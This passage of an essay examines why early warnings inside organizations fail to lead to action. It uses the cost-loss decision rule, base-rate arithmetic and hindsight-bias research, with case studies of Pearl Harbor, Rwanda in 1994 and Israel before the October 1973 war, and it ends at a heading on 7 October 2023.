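# Why early warnings inside organizations fail to trigger action

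## From forecast to action: what a warning is and when it should be acted on

Early warning is the practice of spotting a coming harm and telling the people who can reduce it while they still have time. Weather services do this for storms, health agencies for epidemics, intelligence services for attacks, and bank supervisors for financial trouble. Companies that build advanced AI have begun to do it for dangerous abilities in their own models. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) gives a broad definition in *Early warning system*, which covers monitoring, forecasting, communication and preparedness, all aimed at timely action.

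Organizations often have a credible forecast of trouble but do nothing or act too late. Researchers who study conflict prevention call this delay or failure to respond appropriately the warning-response gap.

### Forecast, warning, indicator, trigger

*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) uses the example of an outdoor event planned for a Saturday. Suppose the event is a school fair, and on Thursday the weather service puts the chance of heavy rain on Saturday afternoon at 30 per cent. This is a forecast, a statement about what will or may happen, ideally with a probability and a date. Nobody has to act on it. Then a parent who has read it phones the head teacher, who has the power to cancel, and tells her that rain may ruin the fair. The phone call is a warning, a forecast of harm that someone delivers to a person able to act on it.

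The caretaker's barometer is an indicator, something people measure regularly because it tends to change before the harm occurs. Many schools own a barometer but have not set a trigger, which is a level of an indicator at which an agreed action is due. The school would have a trigger if, for example, it agreed in May that the fair would move indoors if the barometer read below 1,000 hectopascals at noon on Friday.

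*(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) reviewed sixty years of American intelligence definitions and found three recurring features: a warning is a communication, it comes in time, and it tries to convince. Cynthia Grabo, an early and influential writer on the subject, treated it as an axiom that policymakers must know they have been warned. By that standard, a worrying paragraph on page nine of a weekly report is not a warning, even if it later proves correct. Proctor also advises against defining "timely" as a fixed number of months. What counts as timely depends on how fast the threat develops and when the recipient can still make a decision. A military attack may take months to prepare, while a response to a new technology may need budget decisions years ahead.

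### From signal to response

For a signal to lead to a response, somebody has to detect it, turn it into a forecast, and deliver the forecast to a person who can act. That person has to believe it, decide what to do, and get it done in time. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) groups much the same steps into analysis, delivery and political reception, and grades each part separately in three historical cases. The grades differ sharply within a single case. Most of the examples below come from that work.

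Organizations can miss a signal because nobody is in a position to see it. The European Union's intelligence centre, for example, collects no intelligence itself and depends on what member states choose to send it.

Forecasting can fail even when the general danger is familiar. British planners ranked a pandemic among the country's most serious risks, but they based their preparations on a forecast of the wrong disease, influenza. The 2018 national risk assessment gave pandemic influenza the maximum impact score of 5 and a newly emerging infectious disease only a 3.

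The hacking of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party, is one of the clearest examples of a poorly delivered warning. American intelligence knew in 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the DNC's network and had correctly identified the group. In September an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) called the DNC switchboard, hoping to brief its cybersecurity team. The DNC had no such team, so the operator transferred him to the general help desk. In a later call he reached an employee, who wrote only a short, unalarming memo, mainly because the employee doubted that the caller worked for the FBI. The DNC did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and in July WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails.

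Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden repeatedly warned their European colleagues in the right forum. The colleagues did not believe them and attributed the warnings to the two men's known hostility to Russia. Scholars were also sceptical. When a magazine polled 905 international relations scholars on the eve of the intervention, only 14 per cent thought an annexation likely.

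An organization can fail to choose a response even after everyone is convinced by a warning. By August 2016 the Central Intelligence Agency had told the White House that President Putin had ordered Russia's operation to interfere in the U.S. election, and officials took this seriously. A Senate committee later found that they had debated courses of action "without truly taking one".

The last step is to act in time. After the floods of late 2023 in Somalia, researchers found that nearly all their participants in Baidoa and Mogadishu had received warnings and that people considered them clear and timely, but most did not follow the advice. According to PreventionWeb's *Why don't people always act on early warnings?*, some distrusted the source or thought that forecasting rain interfered with God's will, which is a failure of belief. Others feared for their safety if they left their settlements,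 or lacked the means to follow the advice, and a better message would not have helped them.

A warning can also come too late to act on. John Bird, once the senior American intelligence officer for warning, said that such a message is not a warning. The time between a warning and the harm it concerns is called the lead time, and every step before action uses some of it up. The final messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, when effective military action may no longer have been possible.

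Some delay between a warning and action is unavoidable. According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), before protecting themselves, people who hear an alert work out what it means, whether it is true and whether it applies to them, and they look for confirmation. Researchers call this "milling", and it occurs regardless of the hazard, technology or source.

De Perez, Berse and colleagues (2022) reviewed the deadliest and costliest weather disasters of this century and argue that forecasts and warnings generally existed, and that the large gaps were in communication and in people's capacity to respond. Because they studied only catastrophes, their finding shows where warnings failed but not how often they work. It still fits the cases above. The DNC and Crimea cases could both be described as ignored warnings, but a better forecast would not have helped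 the DNC, nor would a better switchboard have helped with Crimea.

### The cost-loss rule

Ignoring a warning is sometimes correct. Ikani counts a warning as well received even if the decision-maker dismisses it, provided they do so on its substance. Since the 1920s, meteorologists have had a test for whether ignoring a warning is correct, called the cost-loss rule.

Suppose that a harm has probability p and would cause a loss L. An action is available that costs C and averts a share e of the loss, where e = 1 means complete protection. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Acting costs C for certain, plus whatever part of the loss gets through anyway, which is p(1 − e)L on average. So acting is cheaper when

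C + p(1 − e)L < pL

and, after taking p(1 − e)L from both sides and dividing by eL, when

p > C/(eL).

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the version with complete protection, in which the cut-off is just C/L.

If an action costs 1 million and fully averts a loss of 50 million, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds 1/50, or 2 per cent. Suppose a forecaster puts that probability at 5 per cent on a hundred separate occasions. An organization that acts every time spends 100 million. One that never acts suffers the loss about five times, for a total of about 250 million. The first organization acts needlessly about 95 times but still ends up about 150 million better off.

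The cut-off belongs to the action as much as to the danger. Keep the loss at 50 million:

- A precaution that costs 50,000 and averts a tenth of the loss pays above 1 per cent.
- If the only effective measure costs 20 million, such as closing a plant, it pays above 40 per cent.
- A memo that costs 50,000 in staff time and averts a thousandth of the loss has a cut-off of 100 per cent, so it never pays at all.

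A forecast of 10 per cent justifies a cheap precaution but not closing the plant. When people later complain that nobody acted on a warning, their complaint is incomplete until they say which action should have been taken.

In practice the cut-offs tend to be low. Richardson collects ratios of C to L from the few studies that measured them: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra aircraft fuel, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. With cut-offs this low, the people making these decisions ought to act on forecasts that will usually prove wrong.

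### The four outcomes

Each occasion ends in one of four ways. Statisticians usually call the fourth a correct rejection, but "correct silence" is plainer. The costs below are for an organization that acts on every warning and never without one, where the action costs 1 million and the loss is 50 million.

| | The harm comes | The harm does not come |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning, then action** | Hit: 1 million | False alarm: 1 million |
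| **No warning, no action** | Miss: 50 million | Correct silence: 0 |

The cut-off is low here only because a miss costs fifty times as much as a false alarm. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same reasoning to the fable. A false alarm costs 60 dollars of work, because six villagers each spend an hour worth 10 dollars running up a hill. A missed wolf costs 600 dollars, the value of three sheep at 200 dollars each. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10 per cent likely, and up to 90 per cent of his alarms could then be false without any fault on his part. The villagers gave up on him after two or three false alarms. The calculation assumes that a false alarm wastes only an hour and leaves the villagers as willing to run the next time.

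When an organization acts on a warning and prevents the harm entirely, outsiders can find it hard to tell the hit from a false alarm, because no harm follows in either case. The record of an organization that responds well to warnings will therefore look worse than it is.

It is much harder to give a warning worth acting on when the harm is rare. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives a formula for how good a warning system must be to beat never acting. Suppose the cut-off is 2 per cent and the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs in comparable situations before anyone considers a warning, is one in a thousand. The system must then be at least twenty times as likely to raise the alarm when the harm is coming as when it is not. If it catches 90 per cent of the harms, it can raise the alarm on only about 4 per cent of the harmless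 occasions. Many sincere and intelligent warners do not come near this, so a decision-maker who discounts their warnings may be right to do so.

Stephenson also shows the rule's main weakness. It minimizes the average loss, but a low average doesn't help an organization that one large loss would destroy. In an example with thirty daily forecasts of a hazard such as a freeze, the average loss is lowest when the system gives warnings on 8 per cent of the harmless days, but the loss in a very bad month is lowest when it gives them on 23 per cent. An organization that fears ruin therefore has a sound reason to act below the cut-off and accept more false alarms.

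The rule's threshold also depends on whose C and L are used. The Cipher Brief's *Why correct intelligence often fails* argues that a policymaker who acts on a mistaken warning faces visible, personal consequences, while the consequences of neglecting a correct one are spread over colleagues, predecessors and the institution. Suppose that a needless shutdown would deny a manager a promotion, and that a disaster, with blame shared across the whole board, would hurt the manager only twice as much. Under the same rule, the manager's cut-off is then 50 per cent, while the organization's is 2 per cent. The essay offers no measurements, but its argument explains how sensible people could fail to act on a 20 per cent forecast.

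### What waiting costs, and what it buys

So far we have treated L and e as constant. But many harms grow while people deliberate, and some grow exponentially, doubling every T days. A delay of d days then multiplies the harm by 2^(d/T). If the harm doubles every three days, a one-week delay multiplies it by about five, and a two-week delay by about 25.

Epidemics behave like this in their early weeks. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of the first COVID-19 wave in Spain, states that delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles infections, hospital admissions and deaths. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* simulates starting both social distancing and the lockdown earlier in England. Starting one week earlier reduces confirmed cases by 1 June 2020 from about 158,000 to 41,000, and starting two weeks earlier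 reduces them to about 10,500. That is nearly a factor of four per week, which implies a doubling time of roughly three and a half days.

Moving the lockdown alone has a smaller effect, presumably because people had already cut their contacts before it began. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* estimates that England's first wave killed 48,600 people. In its model, locking down one week earlier reduces deaths to 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400), and locking down one week later raises them to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700). The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* also estimates that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths. These figures cover only the first wave, and the modellers note that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come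 sooner.

A response also takes time to work. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) considers the short doubling time together with the long delay before interventions take effect. If that delay is nine days and the harm doubles every three, the harm grows eightfold after the decision, so a government that waits until the damage is as large as it can bear will end up with eight times as much.

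But tomorrow's forecast is usually better than today's. In the school fair example, Thursday's forecast gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Cancelling costs 1,000 dollars on Thursday and 4,000 on Friday, and a washout costs 10,000. The plain rule puts Thursday's cut-off at 10 per cent, so the head teacher should cancel. She might, however, know that by Friday the forecast will either rise to 80 per cent, which happens one time in three, or drop to 5 per cent. If she waits, she has a one-in-three chance of paying the Friday fee and otherwise runs a 5 per cent risk of a washout. Waiting therefore costs about 1,670 dollars on average, so she should still cancel on Thursday. If the Friday fee were 1,500 dollars, waiting would cost only about 830 on average, and she should wait even though Thursday's forecast is the same.

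Jewson and colleagues prove the general version. The choice between cancelling now and waiting for the next forecast depends on two probabilities that weather services do not normally publish: the chance that the next forecast will call for cancelling, and the chance of bad weather if that forecast does not. If cancelling costs the same on both days, cancelling early is never better than waiting. Their method beat simpler rules overall on real temperature forecasts, though not in every setting.

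The same reasoning covers a harm that grows. Suppose a week's wait will show for certain whether the danger is real, and let D be the extra damage done in that week if it is. Acting now costs C for sure. Waiting costs C + D if the danger is real, which has probability p, and nothing otherwise. Acting now is better when p exceeds C/(C + D). If C is 1 million and the harm would grow from 2.5 million to 12.5 million in the week, D is 10 million and the cut-off is about 9 per cent. If no better information were coming, the cut-off would be about 2 per cent. Real information is never perfect, so the right cut-off lies between the two. Waiting for more data is therefore reasonable after a 5 per cent warning if the data will settle the matter within the week, but not after a 20 per cent warning.

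### Five explanations

There are five rival explanations for why warnings that passed this test still produced no action. The first is that most ignored warnings were unclear at the time and seem plain only because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overstate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. The second is that the warnings were clear enough, but decision-makers explained them away. The third is that the organization's layers and routines filter out a warning before it reaches anyone with the power to act. Meyer, De Franco and Otto, who study warnings of violent conflict, offer a fourth explanation, that the warner fails to persuade. The fifth is that people rarely act on a warning unless they have agreed beforehand on what they will do when it comes.

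## The view that most ignored warnings were unclear at the time

Some people think most ignored warnings were unclear when they arrived. They accept that officials sometimes ignore a good warning, but think this happens much less often than the histories suggest, because historians start from the disaster and work backwards. After a disaster, investigators search the files, find the memo that turned out to be right and ask how anyone could have ignored it. But the officials received that memo among many others, most of them about things that never happened.

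### Pearl Harbor

The classic example is Japan's surprise attack on the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter accepted that American agencies had held signs of the attack. She distinguished signals, which pointed to what Japan was actually going to do, from what she called noise, the mass of incomplete and often conflicting information around them. Much of the noise pointed to other plausible Japanese attacks, such as a move south or into Siberia. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* adds that some intelligence suggested the Panama Canal or the Philippines. An official who took every sign seriously would have had to prepare for attacks in places thousands of miles apart.

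Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, earlier alarms had come to nothing and left the United States less alert, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Wohlstetter wrote that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," and these reasons for doubt are hard to appreciate once the target is known.

But only part of her account supports the view that the warnings were unclear. Bureaucracy slowed some signals and secrecy rules kept others from being passed on, which are different problems from a lack of clarity. The book's foreword identifies the danger as "a poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for familiar threats instead of likely ones. *Pearl Harbor*, a once-confidential CIA article by Northridge with the same main title, stresses national stereotypes and wishful thinking.

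*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* helps to test whether someone with all the pieces and none of these handicaps would have seen the attack coming. It models an analyst who revises the probability of each possible attack as signals arrive, and who must decide whether to alert a superior or wait for more. Applied to Pearl Harbor, the model shows that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was quite informative, though people at the time misread it. Even so, the probabilities of the various attacks were fairly low. Wohlstetter therefore seems to have been right on the narrow question of whether the warnings were clear.

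### Betts's argument that failures are inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, built a general argument out of cases like this one. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Evidence about an enemy's intentions is ambiguous. There may be too little of it, or so much that it conflicts.
2. Analysts who face ambiguous evidence tend to hedge. A hedged estimate tells leaders little, and they can pick out whichever part supports the policy they already favour.
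3. Leaders fill the gaps with instinct and preconception. They have little time to examine their own assumptions, and nobody can legislate how they think.
4. Reforms do not solve these problems. Most of them create new faults while curing old ones, and the expensive ones decay if the people who use intelligence see no practical benefit.
5. Reform can therefore make failures rarer, but some will always happen.

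The argument depends most on the fourth premise, since without it a better organization could deal with the other three. One common proposal is that analysts should always assume the worst. This is expensive, and officials become less sensitive to the real threats when every threat counts as serious. Another is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue the opposite case. Trujillo (2012) explains in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* that leaders may then dismiss a sound objection because they know somebody had to make it.

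The lessons drawn from past failures also conflict. In the 1974 Cyprus crisis, decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to considered analysis. Before the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, they disregarded fresh warning signs because analysts had played down the chance of war. A rule written to prevent either failure would have made the other more likely. The Federation of American Scientists gives a similar pair of examples in its review of a later book by Betts. After the exposure of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, overseers wanted agencies to restrict the circulation of secrets. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the main recommendation was to share more.

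The argument is convincing, but people sometimes apply it too broadly. That some failures are inevitable does not show that a particular one was, just as the inevitability of some road accidents does not show whether a particular driver was careless. Betts also only partly supports the view that ignored warnings were unclear. Only his first two premises concern clarity, and he thought that the most crucial mistakes came most often from decision-makers, who frequently hear a correct estimate and dismiss it.

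Trujillo applies the theory to 11 September and finds that Presidents Clinton and Bush both understood the threat from Osama bin Laden. The president's daily intelligence briefing of 6 August 2001 indicated likely targets and methods, but nobody knew the precise plan. Whether that counts as a clear warning depends on the action it would have to justify. It was arguably clear enough to justify tighter airline security, but it was far too vague to justify grounding every aircraft on 11 September.

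### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

Wohlstetter's remark about crystal-clear signals was a historian's impression. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who says in *Hindsight bias* that her book strongly influenced him, tested the idea in an experiment. For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975), he gave students a 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know. One event was the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

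One group of students read only the description. Four other groups read the same text with a sentence added at the end that reported one of the four outcomes as what had happened. Three of these four endings were false. All the students then estimated from the description how likely each outcome had been.

Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57 per cent. Estimates of the chance of a Gurkha victory were also higher among students who had read that the Gurkhas won, at 38 per cent compared with 21 per cent. Fischhoff found the same pattern with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two patients in psychotherapy.

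The students also used a seven-point scale to rate how much each fact in the description mattered. The fact that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 5.8 among students who had read of a British victory and 4.1 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory. Similarly, a sentence in an intelligence file can look like background until the reader knows what happened.

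Fischhoff then checked whether people could set the ending aside if he asked them to.

| What students who knew an ending had to do | Cases in which they rated that ending likelier than uninformed students did | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how likely each outcome had been | 24 of 24 | 10.8 points |
| Answer as if they did not know the ending | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points |
| Guess the answers of other students who did not know it | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points |

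Part of the rise in the first row may be reasonable, because a person who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare. That reasoning does not apply to the other two rows, where people had to describe the judgment of somebody who did not know the outcome. Asking them to try hard made little difference. Every inquiry into an ignored warning involves the same task. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists one success, in 2021, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. The successful attempt repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which is moderately large. The bias is probably real, but the 1975 figures can't be taken as its fixed size.

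They are still useful for a rough check on how much hindsight could explain. On average, reading that an outcome had happened doubled the odds that students gave it, and in the most extreme case it multiplied them by 3.5. If an investigator reads the files after a disaster and concludes that the warnings had made it 30 per cent likely, halving the odds gives a beforehand estimate of about 18 per cent, and dividing them by 3.5 gives 11 per cent. Both figures are well above the cut-offs of a few per cent that are common under the cost-loss rule. Hindsight of this size can make a modest warning look strong, but it can't explain why the investigator found a warning at all.

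Hindsight may distort real investigations more than it distorted judgments in Fischhoff's experiment. His students all read the same description of a distant war, and those told the outcome learned it from one added sentence. An investigator knows that people died and works from a file that others have already sorted by relevance. Hindsight bias was also strongest for the outcomes that students had thought least likely, and most disasters seem unlikely beforehand.

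### Rwanda in 1994

The Rwandan genocide began on 6 April 1994 and, according to *Preventing the Bloodbath*, killed about 800,000 people in a hundred days. Most were members of the Tutsi minority. It has become the standard example of a disaster that the world knew about and allowed to happen. Human Rights Watch has published a dated list of signs from November 1993 onwards and calls the warnings "many and convincing". One of its researchers writes in Good Authority's *What did the Clinton administration know about Rwanda* that the team wanted the list to disprove many diplomats' claim that they had not known what was happening.

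Christoph Meyer was puzzled by the standard account, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019). He wondered how officials could have completely ignored warnings that were so plentiful, timely and good, so he and his co-authors went back to the sources that scholars cite as warnings of the genocide. In *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) distinguish indications, or signs of trouble, from actual warnings. They found that most of the cited sources contained no warning and were more ambiguous than later writers claim. They attribute these claims partly to hindsight bias, and conclude that a lack of persuasive warnings was as much of a problem as a lack of will or ability to respond.

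The Human Rights Watch list illustrates this view. In early December 1993, six buses full of militia trainees stopped to refuel at an army camp. On the first two days of January, soldiers checked that a building that housed the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), the Tutsi-led rebel movement, was within range of their weapons. Both facts are ominous, but neither is a forecast, and the second suggests a return to civil war more than a genocide. Other entries concern different dangers. General Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers, asked for more troops because he feared that violence would spread from neighbouring Burundi. In an analysis published by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, he reported that both the government army and the RPF might be preparing to break the peace agreement. He could not rule out that government sympathizers in RPF dress had carried out some apparent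 RPF incursions.

Even people who gave warnings often warned of something smaller than what happened. David Rawson, the American ambassador to Rwanda when the 1994 genocide began, recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2019) that the embassy told Washington to expect massive political violence. He adds that it did not foresee the scale and relied more on intuition than on hard data. A UN human rights official raised the question of genocide as early as August 1993, in a report that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum also lists, but that report described massacres that had already taken place.

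A few documents remain after this sorting. On 3 December 1993, senior Rwandan officers wrote to Dallaire that more massacres were being prepared and would spread across the country, starting in areas where many Tutsi lived. On 25 February 1994, the Belgian foreign ministry sent its UN delegation a message warning of genocide.

The best-known warning is Dallaire's cable to UN headquarters on 11 January. A militia commander had told Dallaire's officers that he had orders to list every Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and that his men could kill up to 1,000 people in twenty minutes. Dallaire had doubts about the man's sudden change of heart and mentioned that it could be a trap. He also said he planned to seize the militia's hidden weapons within 36 hours. Headquarters replied the next day that his mandate did not permit the raid, and told him to take the information to the Rwandan president and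 three ambassadors. An officer Dallaire sent to check the weapons stores found that the commander had told the truth about them.

Meyer and his co-authors are persuasive about most of the list, but the January cable was specific, and a check confirmed part of it. The reason headquarters gave for refusing the raid had nothing to do with the message's clarity. Lack of clarity therefore explains why few people foresaw a genocide of that size, but not why the UN left the weapons where they were.

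The list also contains only Rwandan reports, as any list of this kind would, and we don't know how many equally alarming ones came from countries where no genocide followed.

### How many warnings should come true

A small calculation shows how much that missing number matters. Suppose a harm occurs on 1 per cent of the occasions when it could. Suppose also that an organization has a warning system most others would be delighted to have, which catches 90 per cent of the harms and gives a false alarm on only 5 per cent of the harmless occasions.

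If harm occurs on 100 of 10,000 occasions, a warning system might give a warning before 90 of them. If it also gives a warning on 5 per cent of the 9,900 harmless occasions, it produces 495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 warnings, or about 15 per cent, are then true.

In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of harms that the system catches and f the share of harmless occasions on which it gives a false alarm, the share of warnings that are true is

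bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

The share of warnings that are true depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs. If the harm occurs on one occasion in a thousand, fewer than 2 per cent of the same system's warnings are true. If it occurs on one in ten, two thirds are true. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the designers would have to cut false alarms from 5 per cent of harmless occasions to about 0.9 per cent to make half of the warnings true.

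In this example, the officials received 585 warnings, and only 90 of them, about 15 per cent, were followed by a disaster. A historian who studied only the 100 disasters would find that a warning came before 90 of them. She would conclude that the system was excellent and the officials were fools, because she would not have counted the 495 warnings that came to nothing.

Real signs can be even less helpful than this. Israel's high command thought an Arab attack was more likely in May 1973, when none came, than in October, when one did. Someone who judged by the strength of the evidence would have expected the attack in the wrong month.

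Several warnings together can be much stronger evidence than one. If a second system of the same quality also gives a warning, and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance that the harm is coming rises from 15 to about 77 per cent. Such independence is hard to achieve in practice. Within two days of Dallaire's cable, the militia commander's story had also reached the Belgian, French and American embassies. A ministry that heard it from its own ambassador and again through the UN might easily have counted one informant twice.

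### When a 15 per cent chance is enough

The calculation shows that most warnings can be false even when the system is good, but this does not mean officials are right to ignore them. Under the cost-loss rule, a 15 per cent chance of losing 50 million justifies a measure that costs 1 million but not one that costs 20 million.

Betts illustrates the same point with a story in a footnote. A man who worked in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 reputedly said that worriers came to him every year predicting war, that he denied it each time, and that he was "only wrong twice". He was nearly always right, but the two exceptions were presumably the world wars, and a government that prepared for war only when he expected one would not have prepared for either.

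*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* similarly argues that although the probabilities were fairly low before Pearl Harbor, the consequences were so severe that a warning based on them might still have been valuable to the people in charge. So even if Wohlstetter is right that nobody could have known, it could still have been a mistake not to take precautions that required little effort. Wohlstetter concluded that "our plans must work without" certainty, which does not justify waiting until the evidence is clear.

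Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that the calculation leaves out attention, treating each warning as if the official had nothing else to do. Betts recalls that even as a low-level member of the National Security Council staff he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work. De Franco, in an essay in Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues (2022), *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention*, notes that a warning can come too early to be useful to someone whose agenda is already full of current crises. It also has to compete with everything that person hears from other sources.

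Suppose an office receives several hundred warnings a year, each with a 15 per cent chance of being true, and can follow up only 50. Acting on a warning costs 1 million. After subtracting that cost, acting on a warning about a 50 million loss is worth 6.5 million on average, and acting on a warning about a 10 million loss is worth 0.5 million. Both pass the cost-loss test, but the office should leave the smaller one alone as long as it has enough large ones to fill its time. If the smaller harm then occurs, an investigator will find a warning that was above the cut-off and that nobody followed up.

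This is a sound defence of officials who passed over moderate dangers, but a weaker one for the largest dangers, which should come first. It also assumes that attention is fixed. If following up one more warning is worth 6.7 million, the office should hire people until that is no longer true. A president cannot add hours to the day, so the defence is stronger for decisions that only a president can take than for precautions that junior staff could handle. The defence does not apply to Dallaire's cable, which UN headquarters read and answered within a day.

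## The view that decision-makers explain warnings away

Some warnings are clear and arrive in time but still change nothing, because the person who receives them finds a harmless explanation. Supporters of this view argue that people fit new evidence to what they already believe and misjudge how fast a danger can grow. They add that officials fear blame for acting needlessly more than for waiting too long. In their view, better intelligence would not help much, because decision-makers would explain that away too.

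Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2025) contrasts this view with Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor. Later studies of other surprise attacks, including the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, found that analysts had reliable warnings but misread them.

### What Israel believed before October 1973

Since 1967 Israel had held the Sinai peninsula, which it took from Egypt, and the Golan Heights, which it took from Syria. A small regular army guarded both fronts, and the reserves needed time to join it. Military Intelligence worked from a theory known as "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), which the Israeli cabinet set up after the war, the theory held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse its airfields, and that Syria would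 launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

The theory was sensible. According to a summary quoted in Shalom (2024), Egypt would not start a war it could not win, and it could not win without being able to bomb targets deep inside Israel. American planners had thought much the same about Japan in 1941.

Explaining a warning away also seemed to work in 1972. That November, sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that President Sadat of Egypt had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. According to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Prime Minister Golda Meir called a meeting on 1 December, where Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, put the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the Suez Canal "close to zero". Two days later Meir told her cabinet that a war "isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might". Sadat then backed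 down, and no fighting broke out on the canal.

New reports in the spring pointed to war in May. According to cabinet minutes reported by The Jerusalem Post, Zeira passed on the warnings at a meeting on 24 April but called an Egyptian attack in May unlikely. In the usual account, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared for war anyway by ordering a costly alert called Blue-White, which included a partial call-up of reserves. No war came, and Zeira had apparently been right twice.

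*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes this account, using minutes of government and general staff meetings. It argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring, that they were preparing for the longer term, and that the reserves came for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If so, the expensive false alarm is partly a story that arose later, and it explains less of what happened in October than people often claim.

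But the same article is more damaging to Military Intelligence, because it describes analysts who went on expecting no war after they got the evidence they had said should change their minds. Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt in April, which met the condition the conception had set for an Egyptian attack. The government responded by telling the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. War came almost exactly then, but the army ignored the directive when the time came.

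### The last days before the war

Egypt and Syria massed unprecedented numbers of forces along the front lines. The Agranat Commission found that Military Intelligence also received many warning reports that week. Its research department explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those of earlier years. Zeira did not use the further means he had of collecting information, which the commission called exaggerated caution.

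Some officers in the branch disagreed. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports that at least four high-ranking intelligence officers urged more preparation, but the two most senior intelligence officers and the chief of staff ignored them. The statistic in that headline is some evidence against the view that decision-makers explained the warnings away. If more than nine in ten Egyptian officers did not know of the war two days beforehand, much of what Israel could overhear or photograph really did look like an exercise.

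By Friday 5 October the branch had begun to doubt its estimate, but its written summary still called war a "low probability" and even "lower than low". The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned* reports that a message from the head of the Mossad, dated that day, began by saying that both armies were poised to attack on Saturday at dusk. At about 4.30 on Saturday morning, Yom Kippur, Zeira told the army that war would begin at 18.00, but it began at about 14.00.

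The Agranat Commission blamed a stubborn attachment to the conception and the resulting misreading of the reports. It also blamed Zeira's promise that he would always give the army enough notice for an orderly call-up of the reserves. The army had built its defence plans on that promise and had no properly detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone. No other body in Israel evaluated intelligence, so the cabinet had no rival estimate to compare with Zeira's.

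The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research. By the same reasoning as the cost-loss rule, it thought Elazar should have asked for a partial mobilization at the start of the week, and for an extensive one by Friday morning even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

### The need for a settled answer

In 2003 the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski proposed a more specific explanation in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*. They argued that Zeira and Yona Bandman, who led the work on Egypt, had an unusually strong need for cognitive closure, meaning that they wanted definite answers and disliked leaving questions open. People with this need tend to seize on an early answer and then stick to it. On this account, the two men stuck to the conventional wisdom that Egypt would not attack, despite later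 evidence.

In *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (1994), Webster and Kruglanski presented a scale to measure the trait. It covers discomfort with ambiguity, closed-mindedness, decisiveness and a liking for order. The Agranat Commission had described Zeira in similar terms twenty years before. It praised his ability but noted his tendency to take "unqualified decisions" and his readiness to act as final arbiter.

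This helps to explain why some officers held on to the theory while colleagues with access to similar reports did not. The evidence is thin, though, because the questionnaire that measures the trait dates from 1994, and Zeira's trait had to be inferred from the same kind of behaviour it is supposed to explain. The trait is also useful in an officer most of the time. In December 1972 Zeira's confidence saved Israel a needless alarm, and nobody would have called it closed-mindedness then.

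### 7 October 2023

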